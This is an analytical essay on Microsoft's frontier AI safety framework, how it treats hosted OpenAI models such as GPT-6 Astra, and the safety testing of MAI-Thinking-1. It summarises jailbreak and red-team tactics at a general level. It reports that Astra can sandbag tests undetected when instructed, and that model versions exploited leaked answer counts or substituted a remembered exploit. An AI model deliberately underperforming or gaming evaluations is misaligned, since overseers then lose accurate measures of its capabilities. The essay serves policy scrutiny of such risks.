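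The lower rating is defensible, because holding back Microsoft's model in the second year would protect hardly anybody and deprive honest users of a useful product. But judging one model at a time can miss gains that add up. Suppose developers hold back any model that adds at least 20 points, and three open-weights models appear in turn, each adding 15 points to the last. All three stay below the limit, but together they leave amateurs 45 points better at the procedure than before the first release.

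California and New York define what is already available more narrowly than Microsoft does. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", so help available only from other AI models doesn't count as public. Microsoft could rate a model medium for weapons because an open-weights model offers the same help, but that help would still fall within the legal definition if it could materially contribute to a large enough disaster.

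### From rating to release

If the hypothetical model is rated high for cyberattack, Microsoft has to protect its weights against most cybercrime groups and against insiders. It limits who can reach the weights, encrypts them, and has testers try to steal them. For critical models, Microsoft admits that current security practices need more work. It expects to use tamper-resistant workstations and to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so copying it at ten megabits per second would take a thief about nine days, which gives the security team time to notice.

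Microsoft also has to make the model safer to use, for example by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring customers for abuse, or releasing it first to a small group of trusted users. It then evaluates the model again and repeats the process until the rating is low or medium. This step's name includes "safety buffer", but Microsoft doesn't specify any margin below the high level.

The second rating depends heavily on how hard the testers try to undo the safeguards. Refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model, so testers who fine-tune the refusals away should give the model the same high rating as before. If they only use clever prompts, the rating may fall to medium. The lower rating is reasonable for a model that customers can use only through Microsoft's servers, but not for one they can fine-tune themselves. Microsoft doesn't say which kind of test it uses at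 this stage.

If Microsoft can't reduce the risk enough, it has promised to pause development and deployment. Otherwise, the executive officers or their delegates receive a recommendation to release the model. The recommendation must explain why the risk is now low or medium, and make the case that the model's "marginal benefits" outweigh the remaining risk and that Microsoft can deploy it securely. The officers can reject the recommendation, but Microsoft doesn't describe any way for them to approve a model that still has a high rating.

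Microsoft explicitly compares a model with open-weights models only when assessing risk, but the same comparison should apply to benefits. If open-weights models already offer most of the dangerous help, they probably offer most of the useful help too, so another model adds less benefit as well as less risk.

Microsoft also doesn't say whether "deployment" includes use inside the company. This matters for a model that is good at AI research, because its developers might rely on it for months before any customer sees it. California requires large frontier developers to review their assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company, as well as before releasing it. They must also comply with their own frameworks, and penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These duties apply only to companies that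 have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, so the hypothetical model wouldn't trigger them.

### When Microsoft tests again

Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment only after "material changes to the deployed model's risk profile", instead of at least every six months. In the change log, Microsoft says this is "to align with emerging industry standards" but doesn't name a standard.

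The change has some merit, because thorough elicitation takes a lot of expert time and an unchanged model will often give the same results as before. The testers may be more useful on the next model. California's act similarly requires large developers to publish risk summaries when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For risks from using their models internally, however, developers must send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

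The main objection is that a model can become more dangerous while its weights stay the same. Someone may publish a way around its refusals, or build software that lets it plan a much longer attack. Microsoft gives two examples of a material change, significant fine-tuning and giving people the ability to fine-tune the model, both of which it would know about. Microsoft doesn't say whether outside discoveries count, or who has to look for them. The six-monthly screening might detect the effect of better tools, but it could miss a way around the refusals, because that wouldn't raise the model's mathematics score.

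Waiting for the risk profile to change is also somewhat circular, since the deeper assessment is the best way to find out whether it has. Microsoft could have kept a yearly assessment as a backstop, which would have halved the work of the old schedule and still caught dangers that nobody had noticed.

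## Microsoft's own models and the OpenAI models it deploys

Microsoft's procedure for screening, rating and releasing a model applies in full to the models the company trains. The framework requires almost nothing for the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells access to and builds products on.

The framework most likely commits Microsoft to assessing only the models it builds and the third-party models it substantially fine-tunes, though the wording leaves some doubt. Microsoft promises to screen any model within the scope of frontier-model laws, without adding that Microsoft must have developed it. Read literally, that almost certainly includes OpenAI's largest models. But in the next sentence Microsoft adds third-party models that it substantially fine-tunes, and it would hardly need to add them if the framework already covered every large third-party model. Microsoft also says in the appendix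 that the framework governs the development of first-party frontier models.

Other third-party models fall under the Responsible AI programme, which Microsoft says applies to everything it develops or deploys, so an OpenAI model gets some review at Microsoft. But the framework doesn't require Microsoft to rate the model on the four-level scale, protect its weights according to that rating, or withhold it if the risk stays too high.

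### The one-third rule

If Microsoft fine-tunes a model with more than a third of the computation that went into the base model, it screens the fine-tuned model. If it doesn't know how much computation a third-party base model took, it assumes 10^25 FLOP.

| Computation used for the base model | Fine-tuning above which Microsoft screens the result |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | About 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
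| 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Unknown (third-party model) | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Fine-tuning a base model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the limit only if it used nearly as much computation as Microsoft's own reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, took before reinforcement learning, which was roughly 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the base model has 100 billion active parameters, the limit corresponds to about 11 trillion tokens of extra training. A Microsoft team that fine-tuned the same model on 100 million tokens to answer customers' questions would use 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the limit.

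The rule makes sense if the worry is that fine-tuning will give a model major new abilities. It does little about weakened safeguards, because undoing a model's refusal training takes far less computation than teaching it chemistry. Microsoft recognises this elsewhere in the framework, which calls for repeating the deeper assessment after fine-tuning that might affect a tracked capability, however much computation the fine-tuning took. But this applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment, and the framework doesn't require one for an OpenAI model that Microsoft only hosts.

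The default is cautious for models whose training computation Microsoft doesn't know. If Microsoft knew that a base model had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, it could use 10^26 FLOP for fine-tuning before it had to screen the result. If it didn't know, it would have to screen at a thirtieth of that amount, so it gains nothing by not knowing the figures for the largest models. Outsiders can't tell which limit applies to a given OpenAI model, however, because OpenAI may have told Microsoft figures that it hasn't published. Microsoft also doesn't say whether separate rounds of fine-tuning add up. Three rounds that each used a fifth of the base model's computation would total three fifths, but none of them would pass the limit alone.

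Microsoft doesn't give a source for the fraction, although it says in the change log that it aligned the framework's scope with regulation. The source is almost certainly the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Under those guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally counts as the provider of a new one if the modification took more than a third of the original's training computation. The guidelines also contain the fallback of a third of 10^25 FLOP, for models with systemic risk whose training computation the company can't find or estimate. The Commission uses the test to decide who has legal duties, while Microsoft uses it to decide when to run benchmarks and also applies it to its own base models.

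### The joint safety board

Before Microsoft had a framework, it and OpenAI reviewed OpenAI's models together. In a submission to the British government ahead of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they had set up in 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. For each review, staff documented how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, using adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. The board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

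Microsoft then ran a separate review of the model inside the product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, the search assistant built partly on GPT-4, Microsoft's testers worked with OpenAI to test the model and then attacked the finished application. Microsoft released the product in stages, filtered its answers, and limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift.

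For OpenAI's models, this arrangement was more demanding than the 2026 framework, because Microsoft took part in a review when a model crossed a capability threshold. But Microsoft didn't publish the thresholds in its submission, or explain who sat on the board, whether the board could block a release, or what happened if the two companies disagreed.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of it informally after a board meeting. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4 and confirmed it only after the New Yorker published its investigation.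 The confirmation covers only the use of the model in India, and the claim that Microsoft bypassed the board rests on the magazine's reporting.

Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. This is weaker evidence of a lapse, since a company can reasonably go ahead after a warning if it adds safeguards.

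It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced its end, but the 2026 version of the framework doesn't mention it. In 2023, Microsoft told the British government to read its submission together with OpenAI's for the full account of how the two companies handled OpenAI's models. The 2026 version doesn't mention OpenAI, so a reader who wants an equivalent account today has to assemble it from other documents.

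### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI affect how many frontier models Microsoft is likely to train and how much access it has to OpenAI's. On 28 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced an agreement under which it "can now independently pursue AGI alone or in partnership with third parties". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The word "now" implies that an earlier agreement had restricted Microsoft, and the first version of the framework dates from that period. When the 2026 version came out, Microsoft had been free to build competing models for four months, which made rules for developing its own frontier models more important.

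Under the agreement, if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared reaching it, the models would be subject to "compute thresholds" well above the scale of the leading models of the time. These commercial limits on computation were unrelated to the thresholds in the framework.

Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement doesn't specify the guardrails or who decides whether they are appropriate. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end sooner, but Microsoft kept its rights to model weights and fine-tuning code, which are excluded from that category.

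Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement with OpenAI on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, though they normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* says the amendment also removed the terms that would have ended exclusivity once OpenAI reached AGI. The April announcement doesn't mention the 2025 compute thresholds, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

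Neither announcement describes a joint safety review, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because both are mostly about licences and money. Microsoft has a financial interest in OpenAI's sales, which could make it a less impartial judge of whether OpenAI's models are safe. When Microsoft announced the 2025 agreement, it held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake it valued at roughly $135 billion. Under the amended agreement, it also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

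### How each company reviews OpenAI's models

OpenAI rates the dangerous capabilities of its own models under its Preparedness Framework. In a report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said that a Safety Advisory Group evaluates the risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, and that a board committee oversees major releases. Under the original plan, the chief executive could override the advisory group and the board could overrule the chief executive, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Microsoft gives a less complete account of who can overrule whom for its own models.

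VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* describes how Microsoft also scans models it hosts for malicious code, software vulnerabilities, backdoors and tampering. These scans protect customers from sabotaged files, but they wouldn't detect that an intact model gives useful advice on making a nerve agent.

Microsoft has more influence over how people use a model it hosts. Under its access rules, it can restrict a model to customers who meet its criteria. Any customer can adjust how strict the content filters are, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off or to change the monitoring for abuse. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and some advanced models may have stricter conditions for turning off monitoring. A customer that tests its own network's defences might have good reason to apply,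 since the filters could block questions it needs to ask.

Microsoft sometimes tests a hosted model directly. Dataconomy reported that Microsoft's red team had examined xAI's Grok 4 and that a source called some of the initial results "very ugly". Microsoft prepared a private preview for a limited number of customers instead of a general release. Microsoft declined to comment on the record, so the account depends on unnamed sources. If the account is right, Microsoft can restrict access to another company's model even when the framework doesn't require it. It is not publicly known what Grok 4 had to do to pass, or whether OpenAI's models face the same test.

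### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack under the Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Customers can use it through Azure. GPT-6 Astra is a good test of Microsoft's division of responsibility because OpenAI's rating makes clear that the model is dangerous without safeguards.

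According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts tested this by giving Astra a target, its source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised the work but weren't allowed to contribute ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

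An outside firm, Irregular, got somewhat less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra also failed all seven of the hardest challenges, but OpenAI still gave it the Critical rating.

Astra would probably be critical on Microsoft's scale too, before safeguards. A model can reach that level by giving a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities. If Astra can do most of the work from a short description of the goal, the user doesn't need much skill. If Microsoft had trained Astra, it would have had to put it through its full procedure for critical models and publish the risk classification.

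The framework requires none of this for Astra because OpenAI trained the model. Microsoft would have to screen Astra only if it fine-tuned the model past the one-third limit, and there is no sign that it has.

### What Microsoft has said about Astra

On the day of the release, Microsoft announced that Astra was starting to roll out through a limited-access programme in Foundry, the Azure service where customers find and run AI models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote that he was "excited to see early customers already using Astra on Azure", as Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Heads For Weekly Drop* reported. Microsoft last changed the announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on 14 September. That version lists the model as available to all Foundry customers, so the limited phase lasted no more than 11 days.

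In the post, Microsoft leaves the safety of the model itself to OpenAI and says that Foundry "complements that model-level work" with tools such as access controls, encryption, content filters and monitoring. Microsoft warns that on-screen content could mislead an agent that operates a computer, and recommends that a person approve any consequential action. Customers remain responsible for choosing suitable controls. The post doesn't mention the Critical rating or Microsoft's own framework, so a customer who read only the post wouldn't know that Astra had crossed a threshold no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

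Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Astra and disclosed more than Microsoft did. AWS's announcement, *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock*, mentions the Critical classification and says that automated safeguards monitor for misuse in real time and can stop activity that goes too far. AWS's documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, also refers readers to OpenAI's safety pages. Commercial caution therefore doesn't explain Microsoft's silence very well, since a direct competitor selling the same model disclosed this information.

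Astra is generally available on Azure, but not every customer can use it to break into a browser. OpenAI said it would limit the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI also trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals. That training is part of the model's weights, so it should work wherever the model runs.

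Safeguards outside the weights don't automatically come with the model. OpenAI says it monitors all use of Astra with tools "involved in our external deployment" for signs that the model is acting against its instructions, but it doesn't say whether this includes Astra on Azure. If a company used an Astra agent on Azure to repair its software and the agent started probing a supplier's network, OpenAI's monitor might catch it, or Microsoft's abuse monitoring might, if it covers that sort of behaviour. But each company may be relying on the other, and neither has publicly said which of them is responsible.

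| Task | Who does it for Astra on Azure |
|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities and rating the model | OpenAI, with outside firms such as Irregular |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | OpenAI |
| Deciding who gets the strongest cyber capabilities | OpenAI |
| Deciding which Azure customers get access to the model | Microsoft |
| Filtering content and approving requests to turn filters off | Microsoft |
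| Watching for agents that act against their instructions | Not publicly stated |
| Choosing tools, permissions and human approvals | The customer |
| The same choices when Astra runs inside Copilot | Microsoft |

HLRNet's *Available today* notes that Microsoft also offers Astra in Copilot, its AI assistant, so Copilot belongs in the table. Microsoft designs the whole Copilot product and can't leave the choice of controls entirely to customers.

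Theft of the weights is another concern, because every company that runs Astra on its own servers needs protected access to them, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. OpenAI says it has strengthened the encryption and access controls around Astra's weights in its own development work. Microsoft promises its strongest protection for models it rates critical, but the framework doesn't require it to rate Astra. Microsoft may well protect Astra's weights just as carefully, because losing them would be a commercial disaster and could break its contract with OpenAI. But the framework contains no public commitment to do so that outsiders could hold Microsoft to.

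### Whether the double role shaped the list of capabilities

Since Microsoft leaves much to OpenAI, its position as a deployer might also have influenced which dangers it tracks. Some evidence for this is that Microsoft leaves harms that depend on the setting to its Responsible AI programme and relies partly on a ban on misuse to deal with manipulation. Both positions are natural for a company that controls many products but didn't train all the models inside them.

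One of the four risk categories in OpenAI's original plan was persuasion, which *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes as "generating outputs that affect users' beliefs". Microsoft left persuasion off its 2025 list although OpenAI, its closest partner, was tracking it. Two months later, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's tracked categories and addressed it through its usage rules instead. Microsoft then added manipulation in 2026. These opposite changes are hard to explain if Microsoft was either copying OpenAI or filling the gaps that OpenAI left.

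OpenAI was already testing for persuasion, weapons, cyberattack and autonomy. In 2025 Microsoft listed the last three but omitted persuasion, so OpenAI's testing alone doesn't explain the omission.

OpenAI's change also shows that a company may prefer rules of use over tests for persuasion even if it doesn't host other developers' models. At the time, Fortune (2025) quoted an unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI who found the approach reasonable, partly because manipulation is difficult to test before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Neither argument depends on whether a company trained the model or licensed it. OpenAI is an imperfect comparison because, like most large developers, it deploys its own models in its products, while Microsoft relies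 much more on another developer's models.

Microsoft was also considering dangerous capabilities in its own models before it published a framework. In the 2023 submission, it said it was preparing for outside experts to test new and highly capable models that it might train, on subjects including biosecurity and cybersecurity. This was in line with a public commitment from that July. At least two of the domains the framework later tracked therefore don't seem to have come from Microsoft's experience hosting other companies' models.

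Google DeepMind and other developers without a comparable partner also chose weapons, cyberattack and some form of autonomy. The 2026 version contains no reference to OpenAI that might link a domain to the partnership, and the 2025 version doesn't appear to either. This is weak evidence on its own, because Microsoft might avoid discussing a business partner in a policy document. Together with the similarity to other companies' lists and the separate histories of persuasion, though, it suggests that Microsoft's double role explains little about its choice of domains.

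OpenAI's influence on the rating system is easier to see. OpenAI promised in its early plan to add security for models with "high or critical (pre-mitigation) levels of risk", as Lokmat Times quoted it. Microsoft's framework also uses the terms "high", "critical" and "pre-mitigation" to identify models that need additional security. The partnership might have contributed to the shared wording, but the plan was public, so Microsoft could have borrowed it without being a partner.

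Microsoft's double role has a much clearer effect on which models the framework covers. Because Microsoft also deploys other companies' models, it has to decide whether it has retrained any of them enough to become responsible for them. Under the test it uses, the framework doesn't cover Astra, which is probably more dangerous without safeguards than anything Microsoft has trained. The law partly explains this, since the frontier-model laws also place their main duties on developers. But Microsoft's framework began as a voluntary document, and those laws don't stop the company from covering hosted models as well.

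### Who should assess a hosted model

There are good reasons to leave the assessment to the developer. OpenAI knows what was in the training data and can test a model long before any host receives it. It can also make a version without refusals to test for capabilities that refusals would hide. If the tests go badly, it can retrain the model, while a host can mostly only add filters or decline to offer it. A developer also has to deal with dangers that arise before release. For Astra, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation and an initial period of restricted use before employees could use the model widely as a coding agent, which Microsoft couldn't have done from the outside.

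Repeating the same tests at every cloud company would also waste the time of the few people who can do them well. If Microsoft rated Astra high for cyberattack while OpenAI rated it Critical, customers might not know which rating to believe, even though the difference could come only from how the two companies word their tables.

Limited access is a weaker reason for Microsoft to rely on OpenAI's findings than it would be for an ordinary host. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with its biological refusals removed, so an outsider can do this kind of work if the developer cooperates. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI also cover model weights and fine-tuning code. Microsoft may have to negotiate the details, but few companies are better placed to check OpenAI's findings.

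Another team might find problems in OpenAI's tests of Astra beyond the two that OpenAI, to its credit, found and disclosed itself. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because the name of a setting revealed how many correct answers each question had, and some unfinished versions of the model had noticed. In a cyber test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one from its training and used that to get in. OpenAI also reports that Astra, when instructed to, can deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it. A second tester with different methods would offer some protection against a model that did this without being instructed to.

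The case for involving the deployer is strongest for the decisions Microsoft makes itself. It controls who gets access on Azure, which filters customers can turn off and what Copilot can do with someone's email and files. OpenAI can't fully anticipate these choices when it rates a model. A model that is fairly safe in a chat window may be much more dangerous with permission to run programs across a company's network.

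*OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post, argues that if OpenAI has to share its models with Microsoft, caution at OpenAI may matter little, because Microsoft could deploy an unsafe model anyway. The reported test in India is the sort of event this argument predicts. The author concedes that outsiders don't know how much access Microsoft has, and that it apparently didn't get every version of GPT-4 immediately. Microsoft can still make a release more dangerous, but since April 2026 it can no longer prevent one by itself, because if it refused to host a model that OpenAI wanted to sell, customers could get the model from AWS.

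A second review is also less useful if the reviewer wants the product to pass. Microsoft earns money from OpenAI's success and from Azure customers who use OpenAI's models. Microsoft reportedly held back Grok 4, but xAI was a much less important partner, so that one case doesn't show that Microsoft would treat an OpenAI model with the same suspicion.

It would be most sensible for OpenAI to measure what a model can do and for Microsoft to measure what its services let people do with it. Microsoft already does some of that work under the Responsible AI programme, but the framework could make it checkable without repeating OpenAI's tests. Microsoft could promise that whenever another developer rates a model high or critical, it will protect the weights as if the rating were its own, tell customers about the rating, and publish who monitors the model on Azure and which officer approved its release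 there. AWS told customers about Astra's rating in one sentence, and Microsoft could have done the same.

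## What Microsoft tested before releasing MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft announced MAI-Thinking-1 in June 2026. Because it trained the model from scratch, it could not rely on another developer to test it, as it can rely on OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *Microsoft tops Google in image generation while playing catch-up on reasoning* (2026) describes MAI-Thinking-1 as the company's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion of them for each token.

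In the technical report, Microsoft AI compares the model with its rivals, using scores that their developers had published.

| Benchmark (percent) | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software engineering) | 52.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 | Not given |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 73.5 | 80.8 | Not given | 80.2 | 73.1 |
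| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 46.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 | 46.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 | 82.4 |

Microsoft AI also had professional raters compare answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model wrote each answer. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49 percent of comparisons and Sonnet in 45 percent, but they preferred Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52 percent to 43. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) calls the model "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a fair description for that benchmark only. Microsoft AI concedes in the technical report that the model "does not lead the field". The Decoder puts it roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, and the results in the table support that.

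### No published risk level

Microsoft promises in the framework to publish a model's risk classification and to summarise the deeper capability assessment in the model's documentation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* gives no risk level and mentions neither the framework nor a leading indicator assessment. It refers readers to the technical report for safety information. Several other fields, including the acceptable use policy, contain only the words "The provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is the provider.

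The model's entry in Microsoft's online catalogue doesn't give a risk level either, but it has more detail about limits. In it, Microsoft AI says it has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or controls in the surrounding software. The entry also refers to a "§2.5" that it doesn't contain, so a longer model card may exist.

The technical report describes a lot of safety work, but its safety sections contain no rating for any tracked capability.

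### Tests of refusal

Microsoft AI measured both how often the model answered harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. For example, a model should refuse to help someone make a nerve agent, but should tell a nursing student how nerve agents affect the body. A model that refused both requests would look very safe if testers counted only harmful answers.

The test prompts came from public benchmarks, outside vendors and conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Other AI models classified each request by topic, sensitivity, likely intent and other features, then wrote a description of a suitable response and graded the answer against it. The safety score is the share of answers to highly sensitive requests that these models rated above 3 on a five-point scale. The helpfulness score is the share of low-risk requests that MAI-Thinking-1 answered properly.

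Microsoft AI compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Sonnet 4.6 in eight categories: CBRN, cyber harm, self-harm, elections and politics, hate, sexual content, illegal content and regulated goods. It reports that MAI-Thinking-1 did better in five, with the largest gains in CBRN, self-harm and elections. However, it counts a category as better if the model was safer, more helpful, or both, so the CBRN result, for example, could mean that MAI-Thinking-1 was more helpful than Sonnet on questions about weapons but less safe.

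The scores are less useful for estimating how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use. Microsoft AI favoured prompts on which the model sometimes passed and sometimes failed. This makes it easier to see whether a new version has improved, but ordinary users will ask many questions that are much easier to judge.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Microsoft AI rewrote 2,500 harmful scenarios into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts, then measured how often each kind of attack worked.

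| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change, such as a standard jailbreak template | 4.4% | 7.0% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Several changes combined, or a mix of languages | 17.6% | 13.9% | 17.4% | 15.0% |
| Attacks that adapt to the model or take several turns | 26.8% | 32.3% | 25.1% | 26.4% |

MAI-Thinking-1 did about as well as its rivals, whose results include their providers' safety filters. More than a quarter of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. If a model could help someone build a weapon, refusals that failed this often would offer little protection against a determined attacker. The prompts covered many kinds of harm, so the success rate for weapons alone could be higher or lower.

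### Red teaming

Microsoft AI's red team ran fifteen rounds of testing during the development of MAI-Thinking-1. Safety researchers and outside annotators tried more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting five to ten conversational turns, across 25 policy categories. Six tactics accounted for most of the successful attacks. The testers asked for harmful material as part of a novel, claimed professional credentials, invented official documents, or got the model to expand a cautious answer a little at a time. They also started with innocent questions and escalated, or got around signs that a user was underage.

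Microsoft AI used these findings for further training. In the categories it considered most urgent, attacks succeeded about 22 percent less often by the final version. The success rate fell by about 44 percent for jailbreaks, 43 percent for hate and fairness, 30 percent for child safety and 20 percent for mental health. These are relative reductions, so a 44 percent fall could mean a drop from 50 percent to 28 percent or from 5 percent to 2.8 percent. Microsoft AI doesn't give a corresponding figure for weapons or cyberattacks.

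The red team worked mainly in English and did not test the model's use of tools as an agent. Leaving out tool use is a large omission, because Microsoft AI trained the model to edit files, run programs and recover from its own errors. The tests covered the risk that the model explains how to break into a server, but not the risk that it breaks in itself. Offensive cyberoperations, advanced autonomy and loss of control all depend partly on what a model does with tools. Microsoft AI didn't publish its draft rules for keeping agents that use tools under control until September.

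Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors also tested the model independently of Microsoft AI. Their tests covered automated attacks, misuse of code, mental health and languages other than English. They found that the model answered requests in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages and says this closed much of the gap, although some less common languages remain a problem.

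Before release, each candidate version had to pass a set of safety tests without doing worse than the previous accepted version. Microsoft AI sets the passing score by comparing the versions it trained in that cycle and finding the point where more safety would reduce helpfulness or quality too much, rather than by choosing a fixed level of risk. A version that passes is therefore about as safe as Microsoft AI thinks it can reasonably make it with its current methods. That version may still be too dangerous to release, which is the problem the framework's risk levels address.

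### No structured tests of dangerous capabilities

Microsoft AI's most important statement for the framework is that "structured dangerous-capability / uplift evaluations" are "out of scope for this release". The statement appears in the account of independent red teaming, so it might apply only to the independent testers' work. But "for this release" suggests something broader, and the safety sections don't describe any such test by Microsoft AI's own staff. Microsoft AI describes fifteen rounds of red teaming in detail, so it would probably have mentioned a test of whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

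Refusal tests can't fill this gap. Suppose two models each refuse a hundred requests for help with a nerve agent. One couldn't explain how to make it, while the other could guide an amateur through the whole process. Both get a perfect score, but someone who removed the second model's refusals would have a dangerous tool. To tell them apart, testers have to remove the refusals and have chemists check the answers, or measure whether people with the model get further than people without it.

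A model's failure to refuse a request doesn't show that it is dangerous either. The judges check whether an answer breaks Microsoft's policies, and a confidently written recipe that would never work can break them as badly as a correct one.

The cyber benchmarks that Microsoft AI reports don't measure the tracked capability either. The version of CyberSecEval it used tests whether a model writes insecure code when asked for ordinary software. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 63 on both parts, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 62 and 56. The difference may matter to a programmer, but the test doesn't measure whether either model could break into a hospital's network.

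According to The Decoder, developers can fine-tune the weights of the new Microsoft models, so customers could weaken the refusals unless Microsoft blocks harmful training data. This makes it more important to know what MAI-Thinking-1 could do if it didn't refuse. The framework's rule about repeating the deeper assessment doesn't help here, because there is no sign that the model had a first one.

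MAI-Thinking-1 probably adds little to what attackers can already get, because Kimi K2.6, an open-weights model, beat it on every benchmark in the table. An assessor might well have rated MAI-Thinking-1 low or medium for that reason. But these are general benchmarks, and two models with the same science score can differ a great deal in how well they answer questions about pathogens.

### Whether the framework required screening

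Microsoft may have skipped these tests without breaking any promise, because MAI-Thinking-1 may have been outside the framework's scope. Microsoft hasn't published its decision on whether the framework covered the model, so the reasoning below is inferred from the technical report.

The first step is to estimate how much computation the training took. The model has 34.7 billion active parameters. It trained on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase and another 3.55 trillion in a second phase with more mathematics, science and programming. By the six-operations rule, the total is:

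6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 FLOP

This leaves out reinforcement learning, but it is enough for a rough comparison with the entry conditions in the two versions.

| Condition for screening | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|
| 2025 version: more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | About 7 percent of the limit |
| 2025 version: Microsoft aims for or expects frontier capabilities | Unlikely, given how Microsoft describes the model |
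| 2026 version: EU presumption at 10^25 FLOP in total | About 70 percent of the limit before reinforcement learning |
| 2026 version: California's limit of 10^26 operations | About 7 percent of the limit before reinforcement learning |

The 2026 version was in force when Microsoft released the model, but some of the training may have happened under the 2025 version, since the model card gives July 2025 as the training cut-off date. Even then, the 2025 conditions probably didn't apply. Microsoft AI presents MAI-Thinking-1 as a medium-sized model that competes with others of its size, so it wasn't trying to produce frontier capabilities as the 2025 version defined them.

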